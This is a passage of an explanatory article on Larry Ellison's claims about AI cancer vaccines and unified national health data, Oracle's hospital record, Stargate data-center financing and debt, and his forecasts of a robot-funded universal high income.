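In *Artificial intelligence and mRNA vaccines are not going to cure cancer*, Vinay Prasad, a cancer doctor who later ran the federal center that regulates vaccines, responded to a clip of Ellison. Prasad expected AI to be useful in medicine, for example to make patients' records easier to use, but was "less excited" about mRNA vaccines, which he said had unusual toxicity. The melanoma trial weakens his argument about mRNA vaccines, at least for this one. But the trial found a 42% lower risk of recurrence or death in one cancer, not a cure, so it doesn't refute the title.

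David Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, said on a podcast that AI models are "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry questions because they learn from human language, Fortune (2026) reported. His warning is fair for chatbots but less relevant to vaccine design, which relies on specialized software trained on biological data.

Some people responded that Ellison had underestimated the immune system, while others claimed that mRNA vaccines would cause a "mass extinction event", according to the Public Health Communications Collaborative's *Claims about AI-driven mRNA vaccines stirs up controversy*.

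The hostility soon spread to the administration that had hosted the announcement. Scientific American reported that by March 2025 the acting head of the National Institutes of Health had asked staff to flag grants involving mRNA to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines. That August, Kennedy canceled about half a billion dollars of mRNA vaccine projects. The projects targeted respiratory infections, not cancer, but they supported the same factories and expertise. Even so, the Food and Drug Administration approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine in August 2026, according to Axios' *Moderna and Merck shares soar on mRNA cancer vaccine* (2026).

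### Dubai: unified national data

Three weeks after the White House event, Ellison spoke by video link with Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. He urged governments to unify their national data for AI: health records, test results and genetic data, along with information on farms, roads, borders and public spending.

Ellison argued that AI models are trained on the public internet but have very little information about any particular country. He thought a model with access to a whole population's records might identify who is likely to fall ill, which treatments work, where crops will fail and who is defrauding the state. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has such data on tens of millions of people, but it is spread across many systems. Ellison saw unifying the data as the missing step. He made a similar argument to companies in his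 October 2025 keynote at Oracle's annual conference, where he said models become more valuable when they can reason over private data, much of which is already in Oracle databases. In health care, he wanted to connect insurers and regulators as well as hospitals.

There is good evidence for part of this. During the pandemic, British researchers used linked NHS records to follow patients in the RECOVERY trial. Within about 100 days they had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among the sickest, a result few countries with scattered records could have produced.

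The privacy objection is stronger for genetic data than for most other data. People can replace a stolen password or bank card but not their genome, which also reveals things about relatives who never agreed to share anything. Data collected for one purpose also tends to be put to new uses, as the ACLU had warned about the identity card. In 2018, Californian police identified a serial killer by searching a genealogy website that people had joined to trace their ancestors. The outcome was good, but none of those people had signed up for police searches. Patients who fear such uses may withhold information from their doctors, which could harm their care.

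Removing names from health records protects privacy less than it seems to. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that birth date, sex and zip code were enough to single out 87% of Americans. A record with a full medical history is even easier to match to a person.

A single system is also an attractive target, an objection Techdirt raised to Ellison's plan in 2002. At some point after January 22, 2025, an intruder copied patient data from old Cerner servers that Oracle had not yet moved to its cloud, and Oracle was notifying hospitals by March. Ellison's defenders can reply that this supports him, because the weak point was an old system and scattered records mean hundreds of old systems. They are right that a single system would lower the chance of a breach, but a breach could do more damage, since a thief who gets into one hospital's server doesn't get a country's genomes.

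The most useful reply to Ellison is that AI can learn from records without anyone pooling them. OpenSAFELY, a British research platform, lets scientists send their analysis to where NHS records are already stored and get back only the totals. In 2020 its researchers used it to study the risk factors for dying of COVID among 17 million adults. This approach is slower and more awkward than using a single database, and it may work poorly for some kinds of AI training. But it would give governments much of what Ellison promised, and a country would do well to find out how much before copying all its records into one database.

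### Ellison's money and Blair's institute

Blair, who interviewed Ellison, runs the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, which advises governments around the world. Lighthouse Reports and the *New Statesman* reported in September 2025 that Ellison's foundation had given or pledged the institute at least £257 million since 2021. Former staff said the institute had a close relationship with Oracle and had promoted the company's technology to governments. The institute denied acting as a sales arm for Oracle.

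Blair was enthusiastic about technology in government long before this money arrived, and he may well believe what he says about it. The institute has also argued for a national data library in Britain on its merits. Still, a health minister who gets the same advice from Oracle and Blair's institute should not count it as two independent opinions.

### Oracle's record in hospitals

A country that followed Ellison's advice might hire Oracle to do the work, so Oracle's record matters. Its largest test is the electronic health record system for American veterans. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave Cerner a contract worth up to $10 billion in 2018, and the first hospital, in Spokane, Washington, began using the system in October 2020.

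In July 2022 the department's inspector general reported that the software had sent more than 11,000 orders for care, such as referrals and tests, to a queue that clinicians didn't know existed, where they went unfilled. A review found that 149 patients had been harmed. In 2023 officials linked four deaths to the system, and that April the department halted the rollout, which had reached five medical centers. It then negotiated a tougher contract and scheduled 13 more sites for 2026, beginning with four in Michigan.

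Most of this started before Oracle bought Cerner in June 2022, so it would be unfair to blame Oracle for the design. The Defense Department also finished installing a version of the same software across its hospitals in 2024. But in April 2025 Oracle's engineers accidentally cut off storage that a key database needed, and dozens of hospitals owned by Community Health Systems had to work on paper for several days. Oracle also had a net loss of 74 American hospitals as customers in 2024, according to the research firm KLAS, while its main rival, Epic, gained 176.

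These losses help explain why Ellison used his keynote of October 27, 2026, to offer Oracle's AI tools to hospitals that already run Epic. He said a hospital could turn on Oracle's cancer module and let it read the records in place, with "no data migration". *Larry Ellison Says Oracle Health Modules Plug Into Epic* (Smith, 2026) quotes his unusually modest pitch: "Maybe ours is better. Maybe ours isn't. That's for you to decide."

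Ellison also announced a patient portal that would work across rival record systems and eventually cover the whole United States. He said officials could use it to see anonymized, up-to-date figures, such as the number of free hospital rooms, which would have helped during COVID. He is right that this would have helped, but hospitals can report their free rooms without sharing patient records. The module for Epic hospitals also weakens the case for unified national data, because a country has less reason to move records if Oracle's AI can read them where they are.

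### The institutes in Oxford and Los Angeles

Ellison is also funding research directly. The Ellison Institute of Technology is building a large campus in Oxford, and in December 2024 it agreed to fund at least £130 million of joint research with the university. The institute works on health, food, energy and the use of AI in government. Its project closest to the White House promise is a £118 million program with the Oxford Vaccine Group, announced in September 2025, which uses AI to study how people's immune systems respond to infection. The program studies bacteria, not tumors, and its scientists expect to learn from carefully infecting volunteers, which takes years.

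The institute has had a difficult start. John Bell, the Oxford professor who led it, announced in 2025 that he was leaving, shortly after Ellison brought in Santa Ono, a former president of the University of Michigan, for a senior role. The Ellison Medical Institute, a cancer research center in Los Angeles that Ellison funds, plans to lay off 88 people in January 2027, according to *Lembaga Riset Kanker Milik Larry Ellison PHK 88 Pegawai di Los Angeles* (Diniar, 2026). No one has announced a vaccine made in 48 hours at either institute.

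### "Most cancers" gone in five to ten years

Ellison went further in his October 2026 keynote, predicting that most types of cancer would be gone within five years, and certainly within ten. He said the breakthrough would reach the whole world, not only the rich, according to *החזון של אורקל*, a Hebrew-language report from the conference (Or-El, 2026). He also said that his mother had died of cancer during his first year at the University of Illinois, and that he had been in denial about how ill she was.

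Ellison's plan starts with clinical trials. Most take place in big research hospitals in major cities, so they enroll patients slowly and those patients don't represent everyone who will use the drug. Ellison wants Oracle's software, connected to rival systems, to let patients join a trial from anywhere, and he described a trial network in Africa that Oracle is involved in.

A week earlier, AstraZeneca and Oracle had announced a plan of this sort, which starts in Abu Dhabi with people whose high blood pressure is not under control and will later cover cancer. *AstraZeneca and Oracle team up on AI to find patients* (Stan, 2026) reported that the agreement is not yet binding, that Oracle will remove patients' names from the data, and that each project needs legal, privacy and ethics checks.

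This is probably the most practical idea in Ellison's medical program. Finding patients is one of the slowest parts of developing a drug, and AI that reads records is well suited to it. But faster recruiting doesn't shorten the time needed to see whether a treatment works. In the melanoma trial, the vaccine group looked no better than the other group for six months, and the researchers' result came from following patients for a median of two years. Merck and Moderna began their previous trial of the vaccine in 2019 and hope to sell it in 2027. A treatment for one type of cancer that entered the same stage today and moved at the same speed would reach patients in about 2034.

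The five-year forecast could hold only if treatments that can eliminate most cancers were already in trials, and nothing now in late trials looks close to that. Intismeran produced one of the best recent results, but even in a cancer that suits it, nearly a fifth of patients who received it had a recurrence or died within two years.

Ten years is less absurd, but vaccines or other new treatments would have to work in tumors with few mutations, such as most colorectal cancers, and in patients whose disease has already spread. Blood tests would also have to find most early cancers, whereas Galleri found less than a third of all cancers. Regulators would have to accept signs of success that appear before recurrence or survival can be measured, and those signs would have to be reliable.

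Manufacturers would also have to produce enough of the treatments. Doctors diagnose about 20 million cancers a year worldwide, while PharmaVoice describes commercial production of personalized vaccines as tens of thousands of batches. The price would also have to fall a long way. Provenge, an earlier personalized treatment for prostate cancer, cost $93,000 when it launched in 2010, and manufacturing initially consumed almost 77% of that price. Its maker went bankrupt within five years. If someone built a 48-hour robotic factory, it would greatly help reduce manufacturing costs.

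## 2025 and 2026: Stargate, Oracle's debt and Ellison's economic forecasts

Ellison mentioned the cancer vaccine as an aside at the Stargate launch in January 2025, where he appeared with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The partners said they would start spending $100 billion immediately and reach $500 billion within four years. SoftBank was responsible for financing the project and OpenAI for running it. Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, were founding investors. Ellison said ten buildings of half a million square feet each were already under construction in Texas. They were in Abilene, where work had begun in 2024, before the project was named Stargate.

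Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, objected within hours. "They don't actually have the money," he wrote, adding that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman replied that this was wrong and invited Musk to visit the Texas site.

Altman's invitation didn't really answer Musk, because a building site shows only that someone has paid for the first buildings. But companies rarely have all the money for a project this large in advance. They raise it site by site, by showing lenders a signed customer contract. At Abilene and several later sites, Oracle has taken on much of the work of raising money, and much of the risk that comes with it.

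### How Oracle makes money from a data center

At Abilene, the developer Crusoe puts up the buildings and leases them to Oracle. Oracle fills them with GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and rents the computing power to OpenAI. Oracle has to commit to the building and usually pay for the chips before it earns anything, and the customer pays over several years. While Oracle is expanding quickly, it spends more cash than it takes in, even if every site eventually makes a profit.

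This has changed Oracle's business. Cloud services brought in 51% of its revenue in the year to May 2026, up from 37% two years earlier, according to Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026). Most of that cloud revenue now comes from renting out infrastructure, whereas 65% came from business software in 2024.

The largest contract is with OpenAI. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years, starting in 2027. That averages $60 billion a year, more than four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. OpenAI can pay only if its revenue keeps growing very fast or investors keep covering the difference.

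$60 billion a year is also nearly as much as Oracle's entire revenue in the year to May 2026, which was $67.4 billion.

The contract greatly increased Oracle's backlog, which is contracted revenue it has not yet earned. In September 2025 Oracle reported a backlog of $455 billion, up 359% from about $99 billion a year earlier. The share price jumped, and Ellison was briefly the richest person in the world. By May 2026 the backlog was $638 billion, and the credit rating agency S&P estimated that OpenAI accounted for about half of it.

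Oracle's commitments last much longer than OpenAI's. In a quarterly filing in December 2025, Oracle disclosed $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers, with terms of 15 to 19 years. If OpenAI leaves after five years, Oracle will still owe at least ten years of rent on the buildings it leased to serve OpenAI and will need another customer for them.

### The spending and the results

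Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure, the money it spends on lasting assets such as buildings and chips. In the year to May 2026, Oracle's operations generated $32.0 billion in cash. Its capital expenditure rose 162% to $55.7 billion, which left free cash flow at minus $23.7 billion, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

For its latest quarter, June to August 2026, Oracle (2026) reported that revenue rose 30% to $19.3 billion, cloud infrastructure revenue rose 121%, and the backlog reached $664 billion. Operations generated $23 billion in cash, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, but capital expenditure was $28.45 billion, so free cash flow was about -$5.4 billion. Customers had paid in advance for about $10.5 billion of the capital expenditure, judging by the figures in Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*.

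Those prepayments explain why two figures circulate for this year's plans. Oracle expects capital expenditure of $90 billion to $95 billion in the year to May 2027, with no more than $70 billion of it coming from its own cash, according to Long's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese-language account of the September call with analysts. Even $70 billion is more than twice the cash Oracle's operations generated the year before, and the full amount is about as large as the revenue it expects this year.

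Oracle has borrowed heavily to pay for this. Puri (2026), in *Larry Ellison's AI Bet Made Him Richer Than Musk*, put the debt at $129.5 billion in August. Oracle also raised $20 billion over the summer by selling new shares, which reduced existing shareholders' stakes in the company, Ellison's most of all. It still pays a quarterly dividend of $0.50 a share, or about $5.8 billion a year. About $2.3 billion of that goes to Ellison if he has kept the shares he held in July 2025.

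Oracle has met its revenue targets so far. At the September 2024 meeting where Ellison talked about police cameras, Oracle forecast revenue of $104 billion for the year to May 2029. A year later, Oracle (2025) raised the 2029 forecast to $185 billion and predicted $67 billion for 2026 and $85 billion for 2027. The 2026 result matched the forecast, and Oracle now expects at least $90 billion for 2027. The 2030 target will be harder to meet. Oracle (2026) is still aiming for $225 billion that year, which requires growth of about 36% a year for three years from $90 billion.

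### Which sites run, and who objects to them

If Musk meant that Stargate would not get built, he was wrong. In Abilene, Oracle has handed over six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of capacity, and OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model there. Another large campus is under construction in Shackelford County, Texas. Across all its sites, Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of AI capacity in the summer quarter, 73% of what it delivered in the whole previous year.

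Sites in New Mexico and Wisconsin were not part of that total, and analysts on the September call asked whether they were late. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, said construction was going well at both and that neither would affect this year's results. But Oracle was still applying for an air permit for the fuel cells meant to power the New Mexico site, and it was still working out the grid supply in Wisconsin. In August, a new route was being sought for a gas pipeline to an important Stargate data center after two refusals, according to a headline listed with Yang's *甲骨文大涨！云业务收入增长121%超预期*.

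In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, a Michigan farming community near Ann Arbor, voted against rezoning land for a data center that Oracle and OpenAI planned to use. The developer and the landowners sued, and within weeks the township settled and let the project go ahead. Residents kept protesting about water, electricity bills and the loss of farmland. The board's vote had delayed the project very little, which may be why opponents elsewhere have concentrated on permits and power lines.

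### The downgrade and the promise to investors

On July 9, 2026, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, one step above "junk", the grade for companies with a substantial risk of not repaying. Many pension funds and insurers can't hold junk bonds, so another cut would force some of them to sell their Oracle bonds and make borrowing more expensive for the company.

S&P admitted that it had underestimated how much Oracle would have to invest. It now expected a cash shortfall of about $42 billion in the year to May 2027, nearly double its earlier forecast, according to Quirke (2026) in *Oracle Is One Step From Junk*. S&P also called OpenAI a key credit risk. If a big customer failed, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use the spare data centers for their own services, but Oracle has much less work of its own to put there, according to Dong in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级*. Dong also reported that SoftBank had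 to shrink a loan secured on its OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion because the lenders couldn't agree on what the shares were worth, a sign that they were nervous about OpenAI.

Some people thought S&P's rating was too high. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* that bond investors were already pricing Oracle's debt closer to junk. In September, Koharki (2026) argued in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* that S&P's own figures supported a lower rating.

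Ellison has mostly left others to answer these worries. Millward (2026) noted in *Oracle Q4 Earnings* that he did not speak on the June earnings call, which was rare for Oracle. He was also not among the executives introduced on the September call. Magouyrk, his fellow chief executive Mike Sicilia and the finance chief, Hilary Maxson, gave the fullest answer on October 28 at a meeting for investors in Las Vegas.

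They said capital expenditure would peak in the 2027 and 2028 fiscal years and free cash flow would turn positive in the first half of calendar 2028. They forecast free cash flow of at least $30 billion in the year to May 2029, when investors had expected it to still be negative. The shares rose almost 11% that day, though they had fallen about 60% since the previous investor meeting in October 2025, according to Cailian Press's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026).

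Oracle also promised to raise at most another $20 billion before the end of fiscal 2030, apart from refinancing old debt. Half of that money is to come from selling shares, although the headline of Ehsan's *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow* (2026) calls the limit a cap on borrowing.

The promise leaves Oracle little room for error. It would have $40 billion of new money, including the $20 billion of stock it has already sold, to cover a shortfall that S&P put at $42 billion for this fiscal year alone. Oracle expects to keep spending more than it generates for at least six months after that. But it can also draw on its existing cash, and its shortfall in the summer quarter was $5.4 billion, about half the rate S&P predicted. If customers keep paying in advance, Oracle could stay within its limit.

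### Whether the bet can pay

The best evidence for Oracle's strategy comes from contract renewals. Magouyrk said that customers had renewed or taken over all the GPU capacity that came up for renewal in the summer quarter, at prices 20% higher, and that most of those chips were at least four years old. This is evidence against the common fear that AI chips will be nearly worthless after three or four years, when much better ones are on sale. Oracle's GPUs were in use 97.9% of the time. Maxson expects about half the backlog to become revenue within three years, and says each project produces plenty of cash soon after it starts running.

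Oracle also signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts over the summer. It says these won't increase the amount of money it needs to raise, because the customers pay up front or supply their own chips.

The renewals are good news, but they are weaker evidence about the 2030s, because chips that were four years old in 2026 date from before the boom, when Oracle was buying far fewer of them, and their contracts ended during a severe shortage. Oracle plans to have more than 10 gigawatts of capacity by May 2028, over ten times what Abilene will have when it is finished, and its competitors are building too. Nobody knows what a four-year-old chip will rent for once all that capacity is running.

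If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle could probably find other tenants quickly in the market of late 2026. But OpenAI is most likely to fail in a slump, when demand for AI is disappointing everywhere and other tenants would be hard to find. Data centers that look full today therefore offer less protection than they seem to. The bet can be reasonable for shareholders, who stand to gain a lot if AI keeps growing, but it is less attractive to bondholders, who at best get their money back with interest.

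### From assistants to a universal high income

Ellison's forecasts about work have become bolder as Oracle's spending has grown. In October 2025 he said AI would assist people, not replace them. In his keynote a year later, he predicted that robots would do much of the work. They would build houses, operate on patients and make deliveries, while governments taxed the value they produced and paid everyone a "universal high income", Or-El reported. *AI will bring in universal income and everyone will get wealthier* (Nagraj, 2026) and *Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison thinks AI could make us all rich* (Hale, 2026) also covered the speech.

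The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. If robots do people's jobs and those people need an income from the government, they have been replaced, even if they are better off. Ellison may have been talking about the next few years in 2025 and a more distant future in 2026, or he may have changed his mind.

According to investor websites, Oracle has recently cut about 21,000 jobs, or 13% of the 162,000 people it employed in May 2025. Oracle is short of cash, which gives it other reasons to cut its payroll, so the cuts don't show that AI took over the work.

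Knight (2026) reports in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* that Musk was using the phrase "universal high income" before Ellison's speech. Knight also quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who thinks long-term income support may be necessary if AI permanently lowers the demand for labor. Amodei would pay for it by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains. Altman no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough and would rather give people a share in the wealth AI creates, for example through a public fund.

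A tax on robots would be hard to apply in practice, because someone has to decide what counts as a robot and companies would redesign their machines to fall outside the definition. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, Muresiano (2026) argues that special taxes on AI and its computing power would damage a tax code that has coped with earlier upheavals. Ordinary taxes on profits or spending would raise more money if robots made the economy richer, and nobody would need to define a robot.

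The size of the payment matters more than the type of tax. Giving $50,000 a year to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $13.5 trillion, which is more than two and a half times what the federal government collected in 2025 and about 45% of that year's GDP. If robots doubled the economy, the same payment would take less than a quarter of it, still a large amount on top of the government's other spending. Ellison's plan therefore depends on robots making the country much richer before the payments start.

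### The house that costs 80% less

Ellison also suggested that robots could make a house 80% cheaper. According to a 2024 survey by the National Association of Home Builders, construction accounts for about 64% of the price of a new American house and land for about 14%. Most of the rest is the builder's overhead and profit. If workers' pay is 40% of the construction cost, which is a generous assumption, it comes to about 26% of the price. Replacing the workers with robots would therefore make the house about a quarter cheaper if the robots were free, and about 13% cheaper if buying, powering and repairing them cost half as much as the workers' pay.

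Robots could also make materials cheaper by cutting the timber, making the cement and driving the trucks, and over several decades this could matter more than the savings on the building site. But even if construction cost nothing, the price of a home would fall by only 64%. An 80% drop would also require cheaper land or thinner margins, and robots can't make more land where people want to live. The claim is easier to defend if Ellison meant only the cost of construction.

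Very cheap houses would also make the high income harder to pay for. If competition pushes the price of a robot-built house down to what it costs to build, the robots' owners have little profit to tax. If the owners keep prices high, they have plenty of profit to tax, but the house isn't 80% cheaper. Governments could tax spending instead, though people would then be paying for part of their own income.

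Altman spoke at the same conference and warned of many dangers on the way to this future. If governments or AI companies held back the development of larger models for safety reasons, Oracle would still owe rent on its data centers for 15 years or more, so Ellison has a strong financial interest in rapid AI development. A slowdown that applied only to training new models would hurt Oracle less, because customers could use many of the same chips to run existing models.
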